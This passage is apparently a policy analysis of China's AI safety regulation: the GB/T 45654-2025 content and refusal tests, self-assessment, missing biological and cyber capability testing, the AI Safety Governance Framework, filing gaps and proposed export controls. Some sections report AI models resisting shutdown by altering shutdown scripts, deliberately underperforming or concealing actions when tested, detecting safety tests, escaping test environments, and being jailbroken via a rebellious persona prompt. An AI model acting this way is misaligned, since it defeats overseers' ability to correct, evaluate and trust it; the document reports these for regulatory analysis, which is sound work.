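The report shows an official that the company's own graders judged most of the model's answers acceptable, on questions the company chose. The official also has the question banks and can check whether the questions are serious or trivial. But the 94 per cent score doesn't show what the 60 bad answers were about. If the bank contains the minimum of 50 questions on separatism, a random half of the bank will include about 25. The model could get all 25 wrong, answer everything else well, and score 97.5 per cent. The standard sets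 no separate pass mark for any risk, although an official could ask for a breakdown.

A model can also pass a round by luck. Suppose a worse model would give bad answers to 220 of the 2,000 questions, for a true pass rate of 89 per cent on the bank. A sample of 1,000 will contain 110 bad answers on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. The model has roughly a 9 per cent chance of giving 100 or fewer and passing the round. The standard doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw, so a company that drew ten and reported only the best would have about a 60 per cent chance of showing a pass for that round.

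Officials often seem to want more than the written minimum. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a technology company that sells content-compliance services, told developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent, because provincial offices often demanded higher scores. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, cited sources who described 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline. The numbers may differ because the two accounts describe different provinces or different sizes of company.

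### What changed from the 2024 document

The safety standard replaced TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). It kept the main numbers: 10,000 keywords, 2,000 content questions, two banks of 500, and pass marks of 90, 95 and 5 per cent. Most of the changes are to the requirements around these numbers.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
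|---|---|---|
| Content test | Three rounds of 1,000 questions: one graded by people, one by keywords, one by a classifier | Two rounds of 1,000: one graded by people, one by software |
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items of each type of data |
| Another company's base model | Must have a filing | No such clause |
| Users who keep entering illegal content | Company acts after three times in a row or five in a day | Company sets the limit |
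| Backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger activates) | Not covered | Regular inspections |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | Not covered | Content checks, logs and security updates |
| Who assesses and who signs | The developer or a third party, with three signatures for an in-house assessment | No such clause |

The 2025 text also drops a check on the chip supply chain and a passage on malware and weapons. It adds detailed methods for checking almost every requirement. Some read like instructions for an outside inspector, who would open the service, look through records and interview the person in charge of intellectual property. SAMR and SAC write that oversight departments and third-party evaluators can use the standard as a reference.

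The minimum of 2,000 questions has never been formally binding. In 2024 it was a recommendation, and TC260 stated that results on recommended provisions did not affect the overall conclusion. In 2025 it moved to the appendix for reference. The list of 31 risks was binding in the 2024 document and is now also for reference, but the 90 per cent pass mark in the main text still depends on it.

The missing clause on assessors matters more for the report that reaches the regulator. Under the 2024 document, a company had to give a separate verdict on each provision ("conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable"), with evidence. If it failed a provision, it could explain what it had done instead to achieve the same effect, or how it planned to comply. The overall conclusion could then be partial compliance. For an in-house assessment, the legal representative, the person responsible for the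 assessment and the person responsible for its legal part all had to sign, though one person could sometimes sign twice. The signatures at least gave officials someone to hold responsible if the results were false. The 2025 standard has verdicts for individual items but no rules for the report or its signatures, so these now depend on what the CAC and its provincial offices ask for.

Companies normally assessed their own models when TC260 was preparing the new standard. SESEC (2024), the office of a European standards expert in China, reported that the pilot trials would rely on self-assessment, with training and advice from a technical support group. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody had hired a third party to run the tests. This may have changed since agencies began to prepare companies for the official test, though such preparation isn't an independent assessment.

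### A model that can hack gets the same score

Suppose the Hangzhou company has a second model that gives the same answers to all the test questions but, unlike the first, can write a working exploit. Both models score 94 per cent, and their reports look the same.

None of the 31 risks mentions cyberattacks by name. A conscientious developer could still include requests for malicious code, perhaps under content prohibited by law, but both models could get full marks by refusing them.

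Real scores are also a poor measure of ability. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, tested 20 models, mostly with 2,100 questions from a bank by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped to draft the safety standard. DeepSeek-7B, a small model, gave compliant answers 86.4 per cent of the time, while Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 84.2 per cent of the time. The top scores were 98.3 per cent for Claude 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, and 98.0 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.

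Five of the 11 foreign models, including Claude and GPT models, which are mostly unavailable in China, met the compliance threshold. Chinese models did better on average in every category. Their lead was largest on questions about socialist core values and China's constitution, and smaller on commercial matters.

Tests of misuse give very different results. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Non-experts who described what they wanted in words got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, later found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 let it help develop exploits. A developer could meet every pass mark in the safety standard without running either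 kind of test.

### A developer that marks its own work

The most obvious advantage of this arrangement is its low cost. To meet the written minimums, staff have to grade 1,000 content answers and 600 answers from the refusal tests, which takes about 27 hours at a minute each. Reading 4,000 items of training text at the same speed takes another 67 hours. Writing the questions and cleaning the data will cost much more, but a start-up can afford the tests themselves. The regulator also saves time, since officials can read a report faster than they can grade 1,600 answers.

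The standard also sets clear targets. The Interim Measures ask for "effective measures", which is vague, but the standard specifies what a developer should count and what score is good enough. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of government rules and company policies, notes that the Chinese rules specify both a minimum amount of test data and an acceptable level of risk for deployment. A company can therefore check whether it is ready before it goes to the regulator.

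*AIR 2024* describes the Chinese tests as red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weak points. Bit Wise disagrees, because the tests consist of simple questions and answers and don't require anyone to keep rewording a request until the model complies. Bit Wise's description fits the text of the 2025 standard better. The standard does mention questions that can cause a model to produce risky outputs, but only as one measure that a developer may use in training.

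That passage suggests that developers use such questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is sensible, but the standard doesn't require a company to keep the questions for its reported test separate from the ones it used in training. If a model was trained on the same questions, a high score is poor evidence of how it will answer new ones.

Grading also involves judgement. Cui and colleagues asked three legal experts to label 249 sampled answers. The experts' agreement was only 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two honest companies could therefore report different pass rates for the same model. The choice of grading software also affects the results. A single AI judge missed about 40% of the answers that most of the experts considered non-compliant, while a panel of three AI judges that had learned from expert feedback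 missed about 5%. These rates are rough because the sample contained few non-compliant answers. A company that chooses its own grading software has little reason to choose a strict grader.

Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies may also use training data that breaks the rules and hide it from regulators. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on the origin of data are hard to enforce. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation of the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The official test rounds limit false claims about what a model generates, but they offer less protection against false claims about its training data, which testers can't see in a chat window.

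Evidence on the safety of Chinese chatbots is mixed. Woo (2025) reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that researchers outside China found them often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. The standard may be part of the reason, but these findings can't separate its effect from that of other Chinese rules or general improvements in training. In the same article, Sheehan said that Chinese chatbots can be easier than American ones to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) in English, and that a motivated user can still get dangerous information out of them.

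Cui and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Chinese. When they told models to adopt a rebellious persona and never refuse, compliance fell from 97.0 to 90.6 per cent for Chinese models and from 88.6 to 61.4 per cent for foreign ones. But their prompt explicitly told the model to reject "core socialist values", which a Chinese model has probably learned to treat as a warning sign. The two findings are compatible if Chinese developers have trained their models most heavily against the kinds of request their regulator cares about most.

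Even an honest and careful test can mislead, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The Singapore lab Neo Research found in 2026 that some Chinese models do this, as does at least one Western model, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Self-assessment seems a reasonable first screen for content, as long as official tests follow it. It is a poor way to learn about dangerous abilities, because a developer has no pass mark to meet for them and may be better off not testing for them when a bad result could delay the launch.

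At least one Chinese state institute also wants better tests. According to Chen, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre said that current frameworks fail to meet complex governance needs. The centre is building the industry ministry's new safety benchmark, so it has an interest in promoting that benchmark, but it also helped to draft the safety standard and knows the existing tests well.

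*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats the standard's numerical thresholds as evidence that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards". The thresholds do show that Chinese regulators are comfortable with a numerical pass mark, and regulators could in principle set one for hacking ability. But the current thresholds apply to the content of answers and how often a model refuses, so they are weak evidence that regulators intend to do so.

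A requirement to measure capabilities is more likely to come from the work on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps and are hard to test with a bank of single questions. TC260's standard is only recommended, but China is developing a mandatory national standard on security requirements for agent applications, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on agent safety. The standard's title alone doesn't show whether developers will have to measure what an agent can do or only check that it behaves as it should.

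## What the rules say about biological and cyber capabilities

None of the documents behind the filing process requires a developer to measure how much its model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. TC260 has written about both dangers since 2024, but mostly in documents that impose no duties. Its 2024 technical rules for filing contained one sentence on weapons and malware, but the safety standard that replaced them left it out.

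In these documents, a company that "shall" run a test has a clearer obligation than one that "should" run it. A company that only has to "pay attention to" a risk may not have to do anything an inspector could check.

### The safety standard

SAMR and SAC use "shall" for most of the standard's provisions and "should" for a few. For example, a company "shall" filter all its training data but "should" store its safety annotation data separately. Appendix B makes the check on storage optional. The standard is only recommended, so even its "shall" provisions are not legal duties.

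The 31 risks do not include weapons or malware. The closest entries are endangering national security, promoting terrorism, endangering someone's physical or mental health, and a catch-all for other content that laws prohibit. If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, a grader could probably mark the answer as unsafe under any of these. The main text also requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme". A developer therefore has good reason to train its model to refuse a request for nerve agent instructions.

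But the developer doesn't have to check that the training worked. The bank of questions the model should refuse only has to cover the first two groups of risks, and the entry on health is in the fourth. A developer could fill its 20 questions on terrorism with requests for recruitment leaflets and include none about pathogens. Even questions about pathogens would show only whether the model refuses to answer them.

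The standard covers cybersecurity in more detail, but almost all of its provisions concern attacks on the company's own systems. Under the standard, a company must audit its development tools for vulnerabilities, inspect the model for backdoors, monitor users' inputs for attacks, and keep its training systems separate from those that run the service. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so such clauses are easy to misread. CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they thought the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

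The section on updates requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its in-house safety assessment after an important update. It doesn't add any new kind of test, such as a capability test, even though the new version may be much better at hacking than the one officials tried. Appendix B checks only that the company has records of the assessment, and nothing in the section requires the company to send them to the CAC.

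### The clause that disappeared

The 2024 document differed in its general provisions, where TC260 wrote that providers "shall pay close attention" to the long-term dangers generative AI could create. Providers also had to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

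The clause required very little, since a company could have paid close attention to biological weapons by discussing them at a meeting. The same section told companies that were filing to carry out the assessment in the document's ninth chapter and submit the report. That chapter has separate parts on training data, generated content and refusals, but none on malware or weapons. The clause therefore gave officials a reason to raise the subject with a developer, but it did not require the developer to submit any assessment results on malware or weapons.

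Bit Wise points out that the rest of the 2024 document gave no further details on these risks, and that the draft national standard, which appeared about three months later in May 2024, dropped the reference to them. The final standard does not restore the clause or replace it with anything similar.

The reason is unclear. The drafters may have removed the sentence because it didn't fit: the national standard includes a method for checking almost every requirement, and it is hard to see how an inspector would check whether a company had paid close attention to something. TC260 may also have decided to deal with these risks elsewhere. Four months after the draft, it published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers both weapons and loss of control. The timing makes this explanation plausible, but it is an inference. In either case, the subject moved from a document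 that companies used for filing to one that they can ignore without penalty.

### Three versions of the Framework

TC260 has published a version of the Framework every September since 2024, each time during China's annual cybersecurity week. It released the first on 9 September 2024 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus on AI safety, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The second followed on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided work on the third, and its data and technology centre helped write it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

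None of the three documents is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first version of the framework a governance "toolbox" rather than a new binding law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares the second version to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

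The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in a state television interview (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that the Framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can measure companies against it. This could matter during filing, where officials have a lot of discretion. If an official asked how a company handles one of the Framework's risks, the company would probably come up with an answer.

**Biological and chemical weapons.** According to Geopolitechs, the first version already included the risk that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. The second explains that extremists could do this with a model that uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it looks up documents and uses them in its answer. Sheehan and Singer consider this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably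 gives it knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This is sensible, but a model that retrieves documents can still find weapons information that was not in its training data. A model may also be able to infer some of that information from ordinary biology and chemistry, which no developer would want to remove. Someone therefore has to test the model after training to find out how much dangerous help it can give.

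**Cyberattacks.** The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a jump in the automation, scale and sophistication of AI-assisted cyberattacks. A separate section lists three dangers. Attackers can carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in everyday language, and can even build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. Defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may stop working. An AI agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system, which in a serious case could cause a widespread incident without warning.

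TC260 adds that in "related research and tests", advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. Dangerous-capability evaluations produce results like these, so the committee that writes the safety standard clearly knows that such evaluations exist and what they can find. It doesn't mention filing as a source of these results. This is further evidence that filing doesn't include such tests, but it is weak because the committee would be unlikely to reveal confidential results from named companies in a public document.

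The treatment of loss of control has changed the most. In Geopolitechs' summary, the first version presented it as an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness and escapes human control. The second version was more practical, recommending that people keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system's operation and suggesting circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In an explainer cited by Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the discussion of extreme risks was among the most important updates.

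The third version describes behaviour that developers and researchers have already reported. Some models have refused to stop when a user told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to finish a task. Others have recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. TC260 also says that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can predict or control, and that this trend needs attention and vigilance. As in 2024, the wording about how to respond is weaker than the description of the danger.

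TC260 acknowledges that this behaviour creates problems for safety evaluation, but the safety standard doesn't require anyone to check whether a model is hiding an ability.

On the day the Framework was released, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from researchers at Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

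### Grading risks and testing models

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the second version added principles for grading risks. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what it does and how widely people use it. The third version keeps these factors and says the response should match the grade. Ten days after releasing the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, according to Sheehan and Singer.

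Grading models by their intelligence may be the most promising route to a testing requirement, because the regulator would need some way to measure that intelligence. But a grade for general intelligence could miss a narrow and dangerous skill. For example, a small model that is good at designing proteins might do badly on a general test. The other two grading factors also depend on how a company uses the model. A very capable model with a few dozen users could receive a lower grade than a popular chatbot, which is roughly what already happens under the test of public opinion attributes.

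The Framework's advice on testing is broad. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the second version, covering research, deployment, operation and use. They include being able to restore an earlier version of a model and checking outside tools for vulnerabilities. The second version also calls for an "AI safety assessment system". Sheehan and Singer consider this recommendation particularly notable, but write that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

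They are less impressed by the passage on open-source models. TC260 warned that these models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and proposed strengthening the assessment of security flaws that spread from base models to the products built on them. That remedy addresses a different problem, since a criminal who retrains an open model is more likely to exploit its abilities than its flaws.

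Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped write the third version, described its three-layer system in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Under this system, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. Filing already includes the first layer and some of the third. Independent verification would be the main addition, if companies or regulators adopted it.

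Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that compliance testing was still incomplete. He wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. None of these tests would measure how much a model could help an attacker.

### Will the guidance become binding?

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the Framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. For example, four months after the Framework's first version, TC260 released a draft plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were already in effect.

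The safety standard is a counterexample. SAMR and SAC issued it in April 2025, seven months after the first version of the Framework, and it contains nothing on weapons knowledge. Timing may partly explain this, since drafting was well under way when the Framework appeared. But the difference between the two cases also fits Sheehan and Singer's view that control over politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. Labels help the authorities control information, and a test of biological knowledge would do little for that purpose. The Framework therefore shows which risks Chinese experts take seriously, but it is a less reliable guide to which ones will lead to a test.

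### The Cybersecurity Law, the CAC's statement and pending rules

China's legislature amended the 2017 Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. They include the law's first specific provisions on AI. According to the law firm Linklaters, Article 20 supports basic research, algorithm development, and infrastructure such as training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment, and safety supervision.

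Article 20 describes only what the state will do, so a developer that has never tested its model for hacking ability does not violate it. The article does give regulators a firmer basis for writing rules on capability testing if they want to.

China's emergency response guidelines for AI cover what to do after something has gone wrong, so they do little to help officials learn about a model's abilities before launch. The same is true of the recent changes to incident reporting that Inside Privacy describes, which clarify the obligations for infrastructure in China.

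In September 2026 the CAC itself flagged risks from loss of control and from the combination of AI and biology, according to *AI Safety in China*, published by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The report came out on 10 September, four days before the third version of the Framework. The CAC's statement carries more weight than another TC260 document would, because the CAC decides whether a service can complete filing. It shows that the regulator is aware of biological risk, but not that it requires developers to test for it.

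A future AI law could go further. Concordia AI covered expert drafts of such a law in October 2026, but these have no legal force and their contents may never reach the legislature. The planned standard on risk grading and the mandatory standard on AI agents are closer to the regulators' own work, but it is unclear whether either will require dangerous-capability evaluations. The proposed export controls do name malicious code and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but they apply to transfers abroad.

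The courts may give developers a different reason to test. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that an opinion of the Supreme People's Court bases liability for software such as chatbots on fault, so a victim has to show more than harm. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. After a serious cyberattack by an AI agent, a victim might argue that a careful developer would have tested for that ability, and cite the Framework as evidence that the danger was well known. This is speculative, and the prospect of such a claim could either encourage companies to run these tests or make them reluctant to keep records of bad results. Fault-based liability would not by itself give regulators any test results before launch.

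The table below shows what each document requires of developers. Where the entry is "no", officials can still ask for a test informally or during an inspection.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Biological testing required | Cyber testing required | Results sent to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | July 2023 | Binding | No | No | Companies must file and carry out a security assessment, but the text does not mention capability results |
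| TC260-003 | February 2024 | Technical document, since replaced | No, only attention to biological and chemical weapons | No, only attention to malware | Yes, in a report on data, content and refusals |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Guidance | No | No | No duty |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Issued April 2025, in effect November 2025 | Recommended standard, close to compulsory for filing | No | No, only checks on the security of the model and its systems | Not under the standard itself, but filing requires a self-assessment report |
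| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | No | No | No duty |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In effect January 2026 | Binding, but addressed to the state | No | No | No |
| CAC statement on loss of control and AI in biology | September 2026 | Statement of concern | No | No | No duty |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick | No | No | No duty |
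| Standards on risk grading and AI agents | In preparation | The agent standard will be mandatory | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

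## Models and releases that filing does not cover

Filing applies to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures don't require anyone to file a model as such, so a very capable model can exist for months without a filing if the Chinese public can't use it.

Suppose the Hangzhou company has completed the filing for its chatbot and has since trained a much stronger model. It could keep the new model for its own staff, sell it to businesses, offer it only abroad, put it into the existing chatbot or publish its weights. The rules are clear only about in-house use.

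### In-house models

The Interim Measures exclude in-house use, and practitioners interpret them that way. Sabio writes in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* that services for "genuine internal research" or for a company's own employees generally fall outside the system. The Hangzhou company's engineers could therefore spend a year using the new model to write code or look for software flaws without filing anything.

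The word "genuine" suggests a limit, but the guide doesn't explain what that limit is. A company that gave accounts to thousands of outside testers would presumably have trouble defending the label "internal".

Officials might still learn about the model indirectly. Developers often use a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one (distillation). If the Hangzhou company offered the smaller model to the public, its application would have to describe the training method. An attentive reviewer could infer from this that a stronger model existed, but the authorities would test only the smaller one.

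The exclusion fits a regulation about public opinion but makes less sense for cyberattacks. Before the company offers anything to the public, a thief could steal the model's weights, or an agent could attack an outside system during a test.

### Products for businesses

Whether a business product needs filing depends on who counts as "the public", which the Interim Measures don't define. Sabio says closed services for business customers need a case-by-case assessment, because the product's structure and local officials' interpretation of the phrase can affect the result. This account fits Bit Wise's anecdotes about officials applying the requirement to business products, and the CAC's records, which note whether a product is for businesses or consumers.

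Suppose a bank buys the new model. If only the bank's employees use it, perhaps to summarise contracts, the bank probably doesn't need to file, and the Hangzhou company may not need to either. If the bank puts the model into its customer app, it is offering generative AI to the public, even if the feature is a small part of the app. Sabio's list of registered applications includes an asset manager's financial assistant and the customer-service bot of Didi, a ride-hailing company.

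The bank can use the lighter registration only if the model already has a filing, so it has a reason to press the Hangzhou company to file. Commercial pressure may therefore lead developers to file many of the models they sell to businesses, even where the legal duty is doubtful. This is less likely for products that customers use only internally, such as a tool that finds software flaws, which is bought mostly by security teams.

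### Services offered only abroad

The wording of the Interim Measures suggests that a Chinese company doesn't need a filing for a service it offers only to users in other countries. Practitioners' guides are little help in confirming this inference because they address companies that want to enter the Chinese market.

It is unclear what a company must do to keep a service "only abroad". The Hangzhou company would have a good argument if it blocked mainland phone numbers and payment methods, but a much weaker one if it ran a single English-language website that people in Shanghai could also use. Officials also have some informal influence, since a company with a popular chatbot at home won't want to annoy the office that supervises it.

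### New versions of a filed model

A large gain in capability does not by itself trigger a new filing under any of the written rules.

Several existing duties can apply when a company updates a model, but none clearly requires it to report greater capability. Under Article 24 of the 2022 provisions, a company must update its algorithm filing within 10 working days when the filed details change, but those details don't include the model's hacking ability. A much stronger model could arguably count as a significant new technology under the 2018 rules and so require a new security report, but those rules don't set a measure of capability. After an important update, the safety standard calls only for the company to repeat its in-house content and refusal tests.

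Practitioners describe a looser system in which the company has to judge for itself. Sabio warns that a registration does not automatically cover every future version of an application. A new model, type of output, use or "agent capability" may change the original assessment. The guide advises companies that build on someone else's model to check that the version they are buying is the one filed and that the filing is current.

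Agent functions are the item on this list most relevant to dangerous capabilities, because a chatbot that can run programs is more useful to an attacker than one that can only write text. But agent functions are a visible addition. If an update made the chatbot far better at finding software flaws without visibly changing it, no item on the list would clearly apply, unless the company or its local office treated the update as a new model.

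Such gains can surprise the developer too. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, said GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities had advanced faster than it expected during post-training, the refinement stage that follows a model's initial training.

The rules also seem stricter for small companies than for the developers they depend on. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's filed model will probably need a full filing of its own. The original developer changes the weights every time it updates the model, yet the CAC seems unlikely to review each update from the beginning. By April 2025 DeepSeek had three registry entries but had released more than three models. This may mean that some new versions go out under an old filing, but the evidence is weak because the public list doesn't show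 updates to existing entries.

### Open weights on a foreign platform

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it ranked first on a well-known leaderboard for frontend coding, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. On 27 July Moonshot uploaded the full weights to Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. The upload came a day ahead of schedule, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

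The filing rules don't seem to cover uploading a model to a foreign website, because the upload is not a service that generates content for people in mainland China. The duty to file falls on whoever uses the model to offer such a service to the mainland public. A company in Chicago that uses it to serve Americans needs nothing from the CAC.

The filing duty in the deep synthesis provisions also covers technology suppliers, and an official could argue that publishing weights makes a developer a supplier. Even then, the developer would need only the easier algorithm filing.

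Most leading developers also run a chatbot in China, so the CAC has usually seen something of theirs. Moonshot, for example, was one of the companies in the official review that the Financial Times reported in 2024. But the Interim Measures don't require a developer to complete its chatbot's filing before publishing the same model's weights. The order matters because the CAC can suspend a chatbot but can't recall weights. Cheung and Wang note that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the weights go once people have modified and shared them.

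### The export controls proposed in October 2026

The first Chinese rules to deal directly with such releases are export controls that the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October 2026. The proposal would revise the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Its 23 AI entries fall into four groups: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

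The ministries set out the details in an annex. 荣 (2026) goes through many of the criteria in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine 南风窗. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) matches several of them to items in the annex. The table shows the entries that matter most for models. "Core data" and "important data" are two grades of sensitive data in Chinese law, and core data is the more sensitive.

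| Technology | Proposed treatment | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's core data and then offered as a service | Export ban | The data alone |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Export ban | The use, plus the performance criteria for agents below |
| Generation and mutation of malicious code with AI | Export ban | None in the commerce ministry's explanation |
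| Large models trained on important data and then offered as a service | Licence | The data alone |
| The most advanced large models | Licence | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top 10 on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export |
| Advanced agents | Licence | For example, planning chains of at least 20 subtasks and completing at least 90 per cent of them, or coordinating at least 60 agents at once |
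| Discovery of software vulnerabilities with AI | Licence | None in the commerce ministry's explanation |

A model needs to meet only one of the three criteria for advanced models, and it can meet one while falling far short of another. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a tenth of the limit, but it would still need a licence because of its size.

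According to 荣, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top 10. Token Runner could not confirm which companies' models the draft would cover, because the ministry names none.

The agent criteria are much closer to a capability test than anything in the filing rules, because a company has to measure its agent to know whether it completes 90 per cent of subtasks. But the criteria measure general competence, so an agent that reliably books travel could meet them as easily as one that breaks into networks.

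The two cyber entries do concern dangerous abilities. In the interview that 央视新闻 published, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said such technologies could help attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger everyone's security if non-state groups obtained them. A program built to produce new variants of malware clearly falls under the ban. It is much less clear whether the ban covers a general model that can also write malware. If it does, it would probably stop most exports of advanced models, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's promise that the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export. If it covers only specialised tools, a general model could be better at hacking than any of them and still be exportable. EconoTimes notes that the proposal doesn't mention GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, two weeks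 after the model's launch.

The spokesperson did not name any biological capabilities among the AI technologies. The draft does ban the export of certain technologies for working with pathogens, but that ban is in its biomedicine section.

### What the controls leave out

The controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign company that installs a restricted Chinese model on its own servers is covered, because that counts as an export, but its staff can use the model through an API, app, website or cloud service without triggering the controls. Lightweight versions that run on a user's device are also exempt.

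This distinction makes some sense because a developer that keeps the weights can monitor its users and cut them off. But it leaves a gap between the filing and export-licensing systems. If the Hangzhou company offered its strongest model only to foreigners and only through an API, it would apparently not have to file with the CAC or get an export licence, as long as the model was not trained on core data. The remote access exemption explicitly covers restricted models, and the spokesperson didn't extend it to banned ones.

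The controls are more lenient toward open weights than the list of criteria might suggest. According to the Ministry of Commerce (商务部), they do not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A new open release is not exempt, but the ministry's spokesperson said it would qualify for measures such as automatic licensing, which would let companies export almost as soon as they report. The controls would therefore apply only once, just before the upload, because the model would then be in the public domain.

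AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposal as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. The ministry says the proposal is routine and targets no country. The takeover of Manus may also have influenced it. Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. China's economic planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026. 荣 says the case played an important role in the new policy, and the draft's rules on foreign takeovers fit that explanation.

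The emphasis on ownership and on China's own data suggests that the ministries want to keep valuable technology in China as well as prevent harm. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who considered the update necessary for national security and to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

### Registration before release

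The consultation ran until 15 November 2026. Token Runner found no amended draft or final catalogue on the ministry's website on 28 October. But the duty to register exports with the commerce ministry has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

A company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under a foreign owner's control. The ministry can add other cases, and the requirement also covers exports that companies had begun but not finished. Each exporter decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

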